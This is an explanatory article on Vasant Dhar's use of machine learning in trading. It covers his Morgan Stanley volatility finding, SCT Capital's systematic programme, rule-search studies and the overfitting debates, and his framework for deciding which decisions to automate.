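# Vasant Dhar on Trusting Money to Machines

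## How Dhar came to let machines trade

In June 2015 Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, published an editorial in the journal *Big Data* titled "Should You Trust Your Money to a Robot?" He answered that it depends on the holding period, the time between buying an investment and selling it.

The robot in the title is an autonomous trading system, a program that chooses and places trades without a person approving each one. Dhar had by then spent about two decades building such programs. He brought machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs derive their rules from examples, to the investment bank Morgan Stanley in 1994. In 1998 he founded SCT Capital, whose programs still trade every day. NYU Stern's *Should You Trust Your Money to a Robot?* (2015) summarises a discussion with a colleague that October, in which Dhar assigned the fastest trading to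 machines and long-term investing to insightful people. His own systems fall between the two, mostly making trades that last days or weeks.

### Before Wall Street

Dhar joined NYU's business school in 1983 and finished a doctorate at the University of Pittsburgh the next year. Artificial intelligence then mostly meant expert systems, programs that applied rules researchers had drawn from human specialists. In *THE AI RECKONING*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Most Important Thing, Dhar says this approach stalled because experts know more than they can put into words, and because expertise can't be cleanly separated from common sense, which nobody could program. As stored data became plentiful, researchers instead had programs infer the rules from recorded cases.

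Dhar had early success with machine learning at the market-research company ACNielsen, where he used it to find and predict patterns in what consumers bought. He also applied the same kind of rule-learning program to scheduling problems. The work persuaded him that these methods could find patterns that people could not. Financial markets looked like a good place to test the idea because data were becoming available and markets are complicated enough that simple rules of thumb tend to fail. He told the NYU Center for Data Science that one of his main career aims was a machine that could learn to trade at least as well as a person with the same data.

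Dhar knew almost nothing about finance when Kevin Parker of Morgan Stanley hired him. He joked to Lorica (2016), in *Is 2016 the year you let robots manage your money?*, that he knew only that prices go up and down. His job was to work with a proprietary trading group (a desk that trades the bank's own money) and to make sense of customer data across the firm. Dhar's curriculum vitae (2015) lists him as a Principal at Morgan Stanley from August 1994 to January 1997.

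### What a trader measures

Readers need a few terms to follow the experiment Dhar ran at Morgan Stanley, and an invented fund can illustrate most of them. Suppose the fund returns 11%, −1%, 11% and −1% in four successive years. A return is the gain or loss as a share of the money invested, so $100 becomes $111 in the first year. The average return is 5%. Each year's return is 6 percentage points from that average, so the fund's volatility, the standard deviation of its returns, is 6%.

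Investors use volatility as a measure of risk, and the Sharpe ratio sets reward against it: the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility. If safe government bills pay 2%, the fund's Sharpe ratio is (5 − 2) / 6, or 0.5. A second fund with the same average return and half the volatility would have a ratio of 1, and most professionals would prefer it. For comparison, SCT Capital's *AQT Program* (2011) reports a gross annual return of 6.88%, volatility of 9.07% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.76 for August 2009 to June 2011. (SCT evidently divided the first number by the second and subtracted nothing, which made little difference while short-term interest rates were close to zero.)

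Someone who buys the fund is "long" and gains when its price rises. Someone who expects the price to fall can sell short by borrowing a share, selling it for $100, buying it back for $99 after a year like the second one, and returning it. The short seller keeps the $1 difference, minus the cost of borrowing, but loses money if the price rises.

Now suppose a researcher notices that the good years were the odd-numbered ones and proposes holding the fund in odd years and government bills in even years. A backtest, which tests a trading strategy on historical data, gives returns of 11%, 2%, 11% and 2%. The average is 6.5%, better than the 5% from holding the fund throughout. But the rule could hardly fail on those four years because they are in-sample data, meaning the researcher derived the rule from them.

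Out-of-sample data, which the researcher has not yet seen, make a fairer test. Suppose the next four years bring 7%, 9%, −3% and 7%. The fund again averages 5%, while the odd-year rule earns 7%, 2%, −3% and 2%, an average of 2%. The rule had fit a chance pattern in the first four years, an error called overfitting. A program that can try thousands of rules in an afternoon is far more prone to it than a researcher working by hand.

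### The Morgan Stanley experiment

Dhar found that proprietary traders wanted to know everything but were unwilling to share anything themselves. So he offered to look at every trade they had made in the past five years and tell them whether they could have done better, without learning their strategy.

He began by adding a description of the market at the time to each trade's record. This included volatility and "stochastics", a family of indicators that show where the latest price falls within its recent range. Each record now held a decision, the conditions around it and the resulting profit or loss. The software's task was to find which conditions separated the good trades from the bad.

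He ran two kinds of program over the records. The first was a tree-induction algorithm, which finds the single condition that best divides profitable cases from unprofitable ones, splits the data there, and repeats the search within each part, producing a branching set of rules. The second was a genetic algorithm, a method modeled on natural selection. Dhar describes its contents as a population of database queries, each a complete trading strategy. The algorithm passed the queries to a backtester, which returned measures such as the drawdown (the fall from a peak to a later low), and then ranked the queries again by their results. A genetic algorithm builds each new round from the better candidates, with some recombination and random change, and over many rounds the interesting conditions come to rank highest.

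At a Friday meeting, Parker asked whether anything had turned up. Dhar said he had a result but didn't know what it meant. When volatility over the previous 30 days was in its lowest quartile, the group's trades tended to be three times as profitable as its average trade. If a quarter of the trades took place in these calm periods, they made three quarters of the total profit.

The traders started swearing at one another. Some had evidently long been telling the others to watch volatility, and they all knew they lost a lot of money when it spiked. Nobody in the room could explain the pattern.

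Dhar needed several months and a lot of reading in the *Journal of Finance* to find the reason, which he now calls "brain dead simple". The group was mostly long US Treasury bonds and was collecting the carry, the income from holding a bond beyond what it costs to finance. Carry comes in small, steady amounts that a sharp fall in price can wipe out. Volatility also clusters, meaning that it tends to stay high for a while after a spike. A spike was therefore a sign of more bad days ahead for anyone who was long bonds.

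Because of the finding, the group added an overlay to its strategy, a rule that cut holding periods from about three weeks to ten days when volatility rose. Results improved. Dhar then guessed that most of the profit on a typical trade came in its early days, and the data supported this. He told the group that its signals were good but went stale. The later days of each trade added volatility but very little return, which lowered the Sharpe ratio.

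Dhar learned only afterwards that the group's strategy followed Elliott wave theory, which holds that prices move through a regular sequence of rising and falling waves. His programs had improved the trading without any information about the theory, and the improvement did not depend on whether the theory was true.

Dhar is the only source for this story, and the threefold figure and the holding periods come from a conversation some thirty years later, in which he offered the three weeks as a rough number. The account he gave Lorica a decade before that conversation matches on the procedure and the months of delay. The pattern was an in-sample finding from one desk's trades, in a period when falling interest rates had been lifting bond prices. The group's results after it acted on the pattern are better evidence. Dhar told the MarketWatch interviewer Sincere, in *My Interview with AI Expert,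 Author, and Professor Vasant Dhar*, that his tools substantially improved the group's performance, though he put no number on the improvement.

Dhar drew a general lesson that he was still putting on his slides twenty years later: "Patterns emerge before reasons for them become apparent" (Dhar, 2014, *The Rise of Machines and Liquidity Patterns in Markets*). The program now generated and tested hypotheses, and the person's job was to work out why a hypothesis held. Dhar warns against settling on the wrong reason, since anyone who looks for one after the fact can usually find one. In 2026 he thought that a language model could in theory take over the search for reasons too, but called this "a bit of a stretch".

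### Why the physicists and economists objected

Physicists and econometricians dominated quantitative finance in 1994, and by Dhar's account they regarded his methods as a kind of voodoo. The physicists liked models that assume a mechanism, such as a price that wanders like a drifting particle, and derive the consequences. The econometricians liked linear models, in which the outcome is a weighted sum of a few inputs chosen in advance for a stated reason. Machine learning satisfied neither group because it assumed no mechanism and often produced conditional rules, such as one that applied "only in the calmest quarter", which a single straight line through the data would blur.

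Some of this was a clash of habits, which Dhar says left him plenty of easy opportunities. But there was also good reason for suspicion. Choosing a theory beforehand limits how many rules a researcher tries, whereas a genetic algorithm tries a great many and keeps those that perform best, including some that did well by luck, like the odd-year rule above. Without an explanation, a researcher can't tell from the rule itself whether it succeeded by luck. The volatility rule was eventually accepted because a plausible cause turned up and the group's results improved, but for several months the only evidence for it was the backtest.

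Dhar now sounds rather like his critics on this point. "It's easy to fool yourself about how these things work," he told Bloomberg, as quoted in NYU Stern's *Professor Vasant Dhar discusses machine learning in finance*. In a video interview excerpted in NYU Stern's *In an in-depth interview, Professor Vasant Dhar shares insights* (2020), he advised investors to look for the flaw in anything that seems to work, because most things should not work in markets.

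### SCT Capital

Dhar continued building trading models at Deutsche Bank and then spun the work out as SCT Capital. Preqin's *SCT Capital Management* dates the firm to the third quarter of 1998 and classes it as a manager of futures funds. Best Practice AI's *SCT Capital Management $350 Adaptive Quant Trading hedge fund is fully automated* reproduces a programme description that lists twelve years of proprietary trading at Morgan Stanley and Deutsche Bank, followed by five as an independent sub-adviser to Deutsche Bank. Counted from 1994, the independent period began in about 2006, so SCT may have existed as a company for some years while its strategies still traded a bank's money.

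The firm's main programme is Adaptive Quant Trading, or AQT, whose published returns start in August 2009. According to the same description, whose date works out to about 2011, AQT trades more than 40 of the world's most liquid futures contracts. A future is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, and selling one short is as easy as buying one. "Liquid" means so many people trade the contract that an order of ordinary size hardly moves its price. AQT holds its positions for five days or less. Some of its strategies follow momentum, the tendency of a price to keep moving in the same direction, while others bet on a reversal or respond to changes in volatility.

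SCT calls the programme "100% systematic". Software chooses the trades, decides how much money to risk on each strategy and constantly adjusts the amounts. In the newer strategies, it also does part of the research. A learning procedure periodically searches SCT's database of market indicators and produces many simple trading rules whose results are largely unrelated, so that the rules need not lose money at the same time. It then combines them into a single strategy. People still choose the indicators and design the procedure. Dhar told the NYU Center for Data Science that his machine differed from most others in finance, which balanced a portfolio's risks but left someone else to pick the investments.

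Such a system responds to news only indirectly. Dhar explained this to Bloomberg during one of President Trump's trade disputes, in a passage excerpted in NYU Stern's *Professor Vasant Dhar is quoted in a feature article on machine learning*. He could not predict how the dispute would end or what Trump would tweet next, and he did not try. Anything that mattered would affect the fund's positions through patterns in prices and volatilities.

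Bloomberg put the size of the AQT programme at $350 million in a report quoted by NYU Stern's *Professor Vasant Dhar discusses how AI is impacting investing*. The fund-performance figures in the report suggest it dates from about the end of 2017.

Dhar's methods have changed since the genetic algorithm. In the 2026 interview with Sincere, he described a progression from machine learning to deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks that can work from raw data with much less human preparation. He now uses vision models, the technology that lets a driverless car recognise what is in front of it, but he gave no figures for their performance. The idea goes back at least to 2019, when he and two co-authors published a paper on feeding several financial series at once into a convolutional network, a type of neural network best known for recognising images (Dhar, 2021). Dhar also works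 with sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states, on systematic signals for trading commodities.

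## Finding weak patterns in noisy prices

Dhar's programs ignore most price movements. He explained why in a paper on GLOWER, a rule-finding program much like the genetic algorithm he had run at Morgan Stanley. In *Discovering Interesting Patterns for Investment Decision Making with GLOWER*, Dhar, Chou and Provost (2000) assumed that markets are unpredictable most of the time, and that a trader should be "generally agnostic but occasionally making bets". A program built this way only has to find a few conditions under which the odds are unusually good, rather than make a forecast for every day.

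The support of such a rule is the share of all cases to which it applies, and its confidence is the share of those cases in which its prediction comes true. A rule that applies every day will probably predict no better than chance, but one that applies once a decade is of little use even if its confidence is high.

### Why trees miss combinations

Dhar and his co-authors observed that correlations above 0.1 between an indicator and what it predicts are uncommon in finance, and that the link may exist only at extreme values or for certain companies. Some conditions may also be useful only in combination. Tree induction handles such patterns badly because it is "greedy", choosing the best single split first and never revising it.

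They showed the problem with 20 invented customers, half of whom spend heavily on roller blades. Splitting the customers by age leaves two groups that are each half heavy spenders, and so does splitting them by state. Only splitting by sex changes the proportion, so the tree does that first and ends up with the rule that men under 35 spend heavily, which is right for 5 of the 8 customers it covers. The tree never finds the rule "Californians under 35", which is right for 5 of 7, because neither age nor state looks useful alone.

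Genetic search recombines complete rules and scores each one on the whole database. A rule about Californians can take the condition "under 35" from another rule, and the combination spreads if it scores well. If the average rule scores 0.5 and rules containing some condition score 0.6, about 20% more rules with that condition should appear in the next generation. GLOWER also adds splits that tree induction finds promising to the search. Once it has found a good rule, it penalises others that cover the same cases, which directs the search toward different patterns. Dhar and colleagues reported that the genetic algorithm took many hours on an analysis that tree induction finished in two minutes.

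Their main test was to predict earnings surprises at S&P 500 companies between 1990 and 1998. They counted earnings as a surprise if they differed from the analysts' consensus by more than half a standard deviation of the estimates, which happened in about a quarter of cases. The programs used some 60 indicators and made their predictions 20 days before the announcement. Over fifty runs, GLOWER's rules had a confidence of 71% for surprises in one direction and 66% in the other, against 64% in both for the tree. (The paper's charts and text disagree about which direction is which.) The two differed much more in support, with GLOWER's rules covering 10.7% and 13.3% of cases and the tree's covering 1.7% and 5.9%. Across 500 companies, a fund using the tree would have about 30 stocks to buy and 8 to sell short, while one using GLOWER would have about 65 and 55.

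The scoring was lenient. A forecast counted as wrong only if the surprise went the opposite way, so a company that met expectations did not count as an error. The percentages are fine for comparing the methods, but they don't show how often a trader would have been right. In a separate test on weekly stock returns, the best version of GLOWER reached 73% confidence and made no prediction in more than 96% of cases.

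### The small-disjuncts experiment

A small disjunct is a learned rule that applies to a small share of cases, and machine-learning researchers had a low opinion of such rules. In one earlier study, rules covering 12% of the training cases produced 57% of the errors. In most fields, a main model explains most cases, and small rules end up fitting the leftover noise. Dhar (2011) argued in *Prediction in Financial Markets* that markets were different because they had no main model. A single formula fitted to every day predicts a return close to zero nearly every day, so any signal worth trading should be in the unusual situations.

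Dhar assembled 44,473 daily records for 12 stock indices, ending on 22 May 2008. Each record had 68 indicators, mostly past returns, volatilities and measures of where a price stood within its recent range. The program had to predict each index's next-day return divided by the standard deviation of its daily returns over the previous 250 days. This scaling made it possible to combine calm and volatile indices in one dataset.

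Dhar allowed each rule at most two variables and three conditions, as in "if the five-day return is above 1 and the two-day return is between 0 and 1, expect a gain of 0.3". The program grew a small tree for every pair of indicators. A tree three splits deep has up to eight end points, each of them a rule, so the 2,278 pairs gave up to 18,224 rules. Dhar repeated this for minimum levels of support from 0.25% to 10%, each time ranking the rules by their average in-sample result. The simulated trader bought an index when one of the top 100 rules applied, sold it short when one of the bottom 100 applied, and closed the position a day later. The score was the average return after buy signals minus the average after sell signals.

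For the main test, Dhar set aside everything after June 2003. He randomly divided the earlier data into two halves of 14,834 records each, trained the program on one half and tested it on the other, and did this 50 times. When he put no limit on the complexity of the rules, their in-sample and out-of-sample results had zero correlation. With a limit, some of the in-sample performance carried over to the test half. The rules with the least support lost the most performance on new data but still did best.

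To measure the loss, Dhar plotted each rule as a point, with its in-sample result *x* on one axis and its out-of-sample result *y* on the other. He then fitted a straight line through the origin and called its slope the yield:

yield = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

Suppose two rules gained 0.4 and 0.6 in-sample, then 0.2 and 0.1 on new data. The yield is (0.08 + 0.06) / (0.16 + 0.36), or 27%. If both rules had gained as much on new data as they did in-sample, the yield would be 100%. For the top 100 buy rules at 1% support, Dhar found a yield of just over 32%, so an investor should have expected about a third of the in-sample gains.

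Then he tried the rules on the period he had set aside, July 2003 to May 2008. Results fell again, though by a smaller percentage than they had from one random half to the other. The sell rules at 1% support had a negative yield, meaning that prices on average rose after a signal to sell. Dhar attributed this to stock markets' tendency to rise, and noted that managers often keep a losing short strategy as protection against a sudden fall.

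The scores for individual indices in the later period, in units of daily volatility, fell sharply once rules had to cover more than 1% of cases:

| Minimum support | Average of 12 indices | S&P 500 | DAX 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.29 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| 1% | 0.28 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 2% | 0.12 | 0.27 | −0.18 |
| 4.5% | 0.07 | 0.23 | −0.19 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.17 | −0.04 |

For an index with daily volatility of 1%, a score of 0.28 means that it returned, on average, 0.28 percentage points more on days after a buy signal than on days after a sell signal. A general rise in the market can't explain that difference, because it would lift both groups equally. The German DAX had a negative score at every level of support.

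### How much could be luck

A search this large will find rules that look profitable even in pure noise. Suppose all 18,224 rules are worthless and independent, and each covers 148 cases, which is 1% of the training half. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the average over 148 cases has a standard error of 1/√148, or about 0.08. If these averages are normally distributed, the best of the 18,224 should be about four standard errors above zero, an average gain of about 0.33. The top 100 would average about 0.24 and the bottom 100 about −0.24, so the in-sample score would be nearly 0.5 even though every rule is worthless. These figures are only a guide, because real rules overlap a lot (each indicator appears in 67 pairs), which reduces the effective number of tries.

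Worthless rules should yield about zero on fresh data, but the random splits meant that the test data was not entirely fresh, which weakens the evidence from the 32% yield. Ten of the 12 indices are American or European, and stock indices in the same region tend to move together. If the S&P 500's record for a given day fell in the training half, the Dow's record for that day had an even chance of falling in the test half, with similar indicators and a similar result. A rule that had memorised the first record could then score on the second. Dhar also chose indicators that people already believed had predicted returns in the past, so some selection happened before the experiment began.

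The later period is the better test because none of its days were in the training data. But all 50 sets of rules were tested on the same five years, so the spread between them shows how much the results depend on the training sample, not how much they would vary with market conditions. The 12 indices aren't 12 separate confirmations either, for the reason just given. The data end in May 2008, a few months before the crash. Dhar discusses October 2008 in the paper as an example of fear taking over a market, but he didn't test the rules on that month.

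He also did not deduct trading costs, which the simulated trader would pay every day to get in and out. If buy and sell signals are equally common, a gap of 0.28 percentage points comes to a profit of 0.14% per trade, and a round trip costing 0.05% would take more than a third of that. Costs on large index futures can be lower, so the strategy might still be profitable, but the study can't show whether it would be.

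### Smith's objection

The economist Gary Smith makes the more basic complaint, in *Be Wary of Black-Box Trading Algorithms* (2019), that trading algorithms are very good at finding patterns but "so utterly useless in judging whether the discovered patterns are meaningful". To show this, he had a computer use 100 candidate variables to fit 9,900 two-variable models to the level of the S&P 500 in 2016. The best model had a correlation of 0.93 with the index. Smith asked readers to suppose that its two variables were the daily high temperature in Curtin, Australia, and the daily low in Antelope, Montana. The program would not recognize this as nonsense, as a person immediately would.

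Smith used the level of the index, which is easy to match by coincidence because anything else that drifted upward in 2016 would track it. Next-day returns, which Dhar tried to predict, are far harder to match by accident. Part of Smith's argument is also out of date. He thought computers could not judge a pattern because they did not know what words mean, and he cited a 2016 contest in which the best program scored 58% on sentences that take common sense to interpret. Language models now handle such sentences easily and would reject the match with Montana weather.

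But they would be less help with Dhar's rules, because combining a two-day return with a level of volatility isn't absurd. Eight years before Smith wrote, Dhar had conceded that, without special knowledge of the problem, a machine cannot tell real patterns from coincidental ones. But he argued that a large collection of rules can work even if no single rule can be trusted.

The arithmetic supports him, provided the rules are independent. Imagine 100 rules, of which 30 have a true edge of 0.1 and the other 70 have none. Over 148 cases, luck moves each rule's average by about 0.08 either way, so nobody could reliably pick out the good ones. The average edge of the whole set is only 0.03, but if the rules are independent, averaging them cuts the effect of luck to about 0.008, which makes the edge easy to detect. If the results of any two rules have a correlation of 0.25, averaging cuts the effect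 of luck only to about 0.04, which is larger than the edge.

So the rules have to differ from one another, as SCT's are meant to. In the 2011 study, Dhar ignored correlations between rules to keep the experiment simple, but said that a real strategy could not ignore them. Averaging can't create an edge either. If all the patterns are coincidences, as Smith suspects, the collection will earn nothing before costs. The only way to find out is to test the rules on new data, preferably a live record, which has to be long to prove much. Patterns that pass may still fade, so Dhar recommended rebuilding the set of rules periodically. In *Machine Learning Won't Crack the Stock Market* (2020), he wrote that he did not believe there was "a code to crack", only a constant search for an edge.

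### The dispute over complexity

Dhar's limit on conditions follows the old statistical rule of using as few parameters as will do the job. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) labelled this "Textbook Rule #1" in their slides, *The Virtue of Complexity*, and said that the fear of very large models was mistaken. Their finished paper, *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Malamud, Kelly and Zhou, 2024), offered a proof that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, and reported that complex models did better at predicting the US stock market.

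Their method starts with 15 monthly variables, including interest rates, inflation and the ratio of dividends to prices. A computer mixes them in random proportions and passes each mixture through a sine or cosine, producing as many as 12,000 new variables. It then fits a weight to each one, using as little as 12 months of returns. With a thousand times more weights than observations, infinitely many sets of weights fit the year's returns perfectly. The method picks the set with the smallest weights, or adds a penalty that shrinks them further.

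Most quants would expect this to fail badly, and in August 2025 Bloomberg's *AQR’s ‘Hard to Believe’ Study Spurs Clash Over AI Use for Quants* (2025) described a backlash from traders and academics. (Kelly works at the investment firm AQR as well as at Yale.)

Nobody disputes that very large models can overfit without making large forecast errors. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for an idealised case in which the variables predict nothing. When γ, the number of weights divided by the number of observations, is above 1, overfitting adds an error equal to the noise in returns multiplied by 1/(γ − 1). With twice as many weights as observations, overfitting doubles the total error. With a thousand times as many, it adds only 0.1%. The model improves as it grows, even though the variables predict nothing, because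 its forecast moves closer to the average of past returns. Better results from a bigger model therefore do not prove that it has found a signal.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, showed that the forecast is a weighted average of the 12 returns in the training window, with the most weight on the months whose conditions most resemble the present. Interest rates and dividend ratios change slowly, so those are nearly always the latest months. The method therefore amounts to a bet that recent returns will continue, and the bet is smaller when the input variables have been volatile. It timed the market well because this strategy happened to be profitable in the historical data.

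Nagel tested this by altering the returns so that gains tended to reverse. The method still bet that gains would continue, and it lost money. He also scrambled the 15 variables to remove most of their predictive content while keeping their slow movement and volatility, and performance barely changed. Both results are hard to explain if the model was learning from its inputs.

Guo and colleagues ran the 12,000-variable model again with the variables properly centred on their averages. With the original authors' preferred penalty, its Sharpe ratio from 1931 to 2020 was 0.45, compared with 0.43 for a strategy based only on the average return of the previous 12 months and 0.51 for holding the market. After 1975, the model and the 12-month average strategy both had a ratio of 0.35, compared with 0.56 for the market.

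In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) replied that the criticisms had little bearing on their theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity, and accept that small samples limit what any model can learn. The distinction matters but doesn't obviously help their case, because when Guo and colleagues let the data choose the penalty, the model with 12,000 weights was typically only as flexible as one with about two and a half weights.

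Nagel reports that Kelly and Malamud argue that an average of many small models is in effect a complex model. By that standard, Dhar's 200 rules together are complex too, however simple each one is. Neither side's results test his rules directly, because the dispute is about monthly forecasts of a single market from as few as 12 observations, while Dhar had nearly 15,000 daily records to learn from.

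The critics have the better evidence on the market-timing result, but complex models may still be useful. In *Is sophistication a panacea?*, Laguerre (2026) worked out when a model built from random variables can beat a forecast of zero. In most cases it can if the penalty on its weights is large enough, and noisier markets require a larger penalty. The trading strategy Laguerre tested did substantially better than simply betting on short-term reversals. He also found that when the signal weakens after training, as Dhar's rules suggest it does, performance falls more for models with more variables.

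## Which investment decisions to give to a machine

The value of a weak pattern becomes clear only over many trades, and the number of trades a program can make depends on how long it holds each position. In his 2015 essay, Dhar therefore gave different answers for different holding periods. In an interview for Gradient Flow's *The O’Reilly Data Show podcast*, he divided investing into three ranges: high-frequency trading, with holding periods of minutes to a day; a middle range of days to weeks; and Warren Buffett's style of holding for months or years.

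Machines have already taken over high-frequency trading. Dhar thinks people can't compete there, because the decisions are quick and numerous and each day produces a lot of new data. For long-term investing he favoured people, because machines learn from past cases and the best long-term investments have few precedents. He told the NYU Center for Data Science that Warren Buffett and George Soros had a gift for spotting extremely rare opportunities and were not simply lucky, as some argue.

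Dhar was not recommending human investors in general, since most people can't spot a one-of-a-kind opportunity either. He said he had never found anyone who always beat the market, and NYU Stern's summary of his October 2015 discussion ends with the suggestion that perhaps nobody can. People who trade often on their own do worst. Dhar told Sincere in 2026 that without a real system they will lose money, and that the more they trade, the faster they will lose it.

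It is still unsettled whether people or machines should make investment decisions in the middle range, where Dhar works. Prices there respond to shocks that neither people nor programs anticipate well. In a passage of the essay reproduced in NYU Stern's *In an op-ed, Professor Vasant Dhar evaluates the capabilities of machines* (2015), Dhar expected robots to multiply and said they might compete with each other as human investors had. In that case, a program could trade better than a person and still not make money.

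### How many bets it takes

Suppose a trader makes independent bets, gains or loses $1 on each, and wins 52% of them. The average gain is 0.52 − 0.48, or 4 cents a bet, and the standard deviation of a single bet is nearly $1. After *n* bets, the average has a standard error of about 1/√*n*. For the average gain to be two standard errors above zero, √*n* must be 50, so the trader needs about 2,500 bets. Even that is not a strict test, because about 23 of 1,000 traders with no edge would pass it by luck.

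How long this takes depends on the pace of trading (the table assumes 250 trading days a year):

| Pace | Years to make 2,500 bets | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ten bets a day | 1 | 2.0 |
| One a day | 10 | 0.63 |
| One a week | 48 | 0.29 |
| One a month | 208 | 0.14 |

The trader is equally skilful in every row. The Sharpe ratio is 0.04 times the square root of the number of bets in a year, so faster trading makes the same skill more valuable and easier to detect, as long as costs stay below the 4 cents.

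The same arithmetic applies to the data a program learns from. Dhar pointed out in 2020 that an eight-hour trading day contains 480 one-minute intervals, so a program that predicts the next minute gets more than 10,000 examples in a month. A program that predicts the next day would need about 40 years to collect that many from one market, and the market of 40 years ago may be a poor guide to today's. Dhar contrasted this with driverless cars, which can keep learning from more data because the laws of motion stay the same.

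A long-term investor can do better than the bottom row suggests. Someone who wins 60% of the time needs only 96 bets, or eight years at one a month. An investor can also place many bets at once, and buying 100 stocks a month would produce 2,500 bets in just over two years. But stocks tend to rise and fall together. If the results of any two have a correlation of 0.25, 100 of them provide about as much evidence as four independent bets, and the wait rises to more than 50 years. SCT's programme gets its bets by trading many markets and holding each position only briefly.

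### Predictability and the cost of error

The essay dealt only with investing. The next year, in the *Harvard Business Review* article *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*, Dhar (2016) proposed a general framework for choosing which decisions to automate. It plots each problem on two axes. The horizontal axis is predictability, meaning how much better than chance the best current systems perform. The vertical axis is the cost per error, in money or some other measure of harm.

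A coin toss sits at the far left of the map. Long-term investing comes next because, Dhar wrote, people typically do no better at it than chance. (He praised long-term investors in 2015, which is consistent with this only if he meant a very few of them.) Short-term and high-frequency trading are slightly more predictable. Spam filtering and credit card fraud detection come after them, and driverless cars are toward the right.

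The automation frontier, as Dhar calls it, is an upward-sloping line across the map that separates the decisions to leave to machines from those to keep for people. The more an error costs, the more predictable a problem must be before a machine should decide it alone. Error rates are therefore not enough to decide what to automate. In an invented example, a spam filter misfiles one message in 100, at a cost of 10 cents each time, so the average cost is a tenth of a cent per message. A diabetes test is wrong for one patient in 1,000, at a cost of $100,000 each time, so the average cost is $100 per patient. The test needs a doctor because its errors cost so much more, even though they are less frequent.

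Problems can cross the frontier. Better data and algorithms move them to the right, while new regulation can raise the cost of an error and move them up. Dhar kept the scheme in his book *Thinking With Machines* (Wiley, November 2025) but renamed it the "trust heatmap". Acronym's *BTS*, a newsletter article about the book, quotes his reasoning that people trust an algorithm either because it rarely errs or because the consequences of its errors are small enough to tolerate.

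Trading qualifies for the second reason. *Data Science Visionary Convinces on Transformative Power of Artificial Intelligence* (Jockle, 2018) reports that Dhar, in an October 2017 talk, placed all three kinds of investing in the corner of low predictability and low cost per mistake. The low cost is easy to accept for high-frequency trading, since one bad trade among thousands hardly matters. It is less obvious for long-term investing, where positions are often large and few. For example, a portfolio of ten equal holdings loses 5% of its value when one of them halves.

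Counting a trader's errors also ignores the size of the wins and losses. The NYU Center for Data Science introduced its interview with Dhar by remarking that an investment banker who is right 60% of the time is a smashing success, but that depends on how much the banker gains when right and loses when wrong. A trader who wins a third of the time, with wins three times the size of the losses, makes an average of 33 cents for each dollar at risk (⅓ × $3 − ⅔ × $1). A trader who wins $1 nine times out of ten and loses $12 the tenth time loses an average of 30 cents per trade. The bond trades at Morgan Stanley were closer to the second pattern, with small steady income and occasional large losses.

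So a losing trade is not necessarily an error, and the horizontal axis works for trading only if predictability means expected profit relative to risk.

### Errors that happen together

The vertical axis, "cost per error", also has a problem because it treats errors as separate events. This is reasonable for spam filtering, but a market crash can make every position in a portfolio wrong on the same day.

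A program might hold 40 positions, each equally likely to gain or lose 0.25% of the fund. If the positions are independent, the fund's result has a standard deviation of about 1.6%, and a loss of 5% or more should happen about once in a thousand tries. With a correlation of 0.25 between positions, the standard deviation rises to 5.2%, and a loss of that size happens about one time in six. If all 40 move together, the fund loses 10% half the time, even though each individual error still loses 0.25%.

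Different kinds of hedge funds can also lose money at the same time. Goldman Sachs compared stock pickers, systematic funds and multi-strategy funds. According to HedgeCo.Net's *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026), the three groups never all fell by more than 0.8% on the same day from Covid to the end of 2025, but they did on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October 2026. People chose many of the positions these funds held, so the problem is not limited to machines.

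Automatic rules can make market volatility worse. Volatility-control funds, which cut their holdings when prices swing more widely, sold about $400 billion of shares between mid-October and late November 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*. Dhar's overlay at Morgan Stanley was a similar rule, and one desk could follow it without disturbing the market. But when funds with hundreds of billions of dollars follow such a rule at the same time, their selling can increase volatility and trigger more selling.

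The framework can handle this if the decision placed on the map is whether to run the program at all, and the cost of error is the whole portfolio's worst plausible loss. Trading then sits much higher on the map than where Dhar put it. How much higher depends on how much the program borrows and how many others hold the same positions, and the record of a single trade shows neither. A crash fits Dhar's 2016 warning that a machine's behaviour is uncertain in situations it has never encountered and that the outcome could be much worse than usual.

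### Edge and capacity

In 2020, Dhar advised anyone considering a machine-run fund to ask what gives the program an edge, whether the edge will last, and how much worse the program will perform as it takes in more money. He had learned about the last two from a high-frequency program he ran in the early 2000s. It rarely lost money, but it could not handle more than a few million dollars. Then a regulatory change that an investor could not have predicted from the program's past returns alone eliminated its edge and created opportunities for other operators.

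Capacity is limited because a large order moves the price against whoever places it. Dhar's example was that a trader can usually buy 100 shares of IBM at the current price but may be unable to buy 1,000. Suppose a program earns 10% a year before this effect, and every $50 million under management lowers its return by one percentage point. With $50 million it earns 9%, or $4.5 million. With $250 million it earns 5%, or $12.5 million, the most it can make in total. With $500 million it earns nothing. A manager who charges a percentage of assets still has a reason to grow beyond $250 million, though each additional dollar lowers the investors' combined profit.

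Larger positions also take longer to enter and exit, so a bigger fund has to hold them longer. It then has less data to learn from and makes fewer bets that anyone can judge it by. As a result, the programs with the most convincing records tend to have the least room for outside money. Dhar says that high-frequency trading is not a workable business for a large asset manager or an option for an ordinary investor.

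He also suggests asking how uncertain the models are. Driving models trained on slightly different data will all identify the object ahead as a pedestrian, but market models trained on slightly different histories are likely to make conflicting predictions about whether prices will rise or fall tomorrow. An honest operator should therefore give a wide range of expected outcomes.

### What the published returns show

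SCT Capital's published record runs only from August 2009 to June 2011, and little else about its performance is public. The AQT programme made money in 14 of 23 calendar months, counting the incomplete ones. Its worst month was January 2010, when it lost 3.71%, and its best was the following month, when it gained 4.97%. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.76 over 22 months, the average return was only about one standard error above zero, so the record is encouraging but could be due to luck. The traditional hedge fund fee of 2% of assets and 20% of profits would also have cut the gross annual return from 6.88% to about 3.9%.

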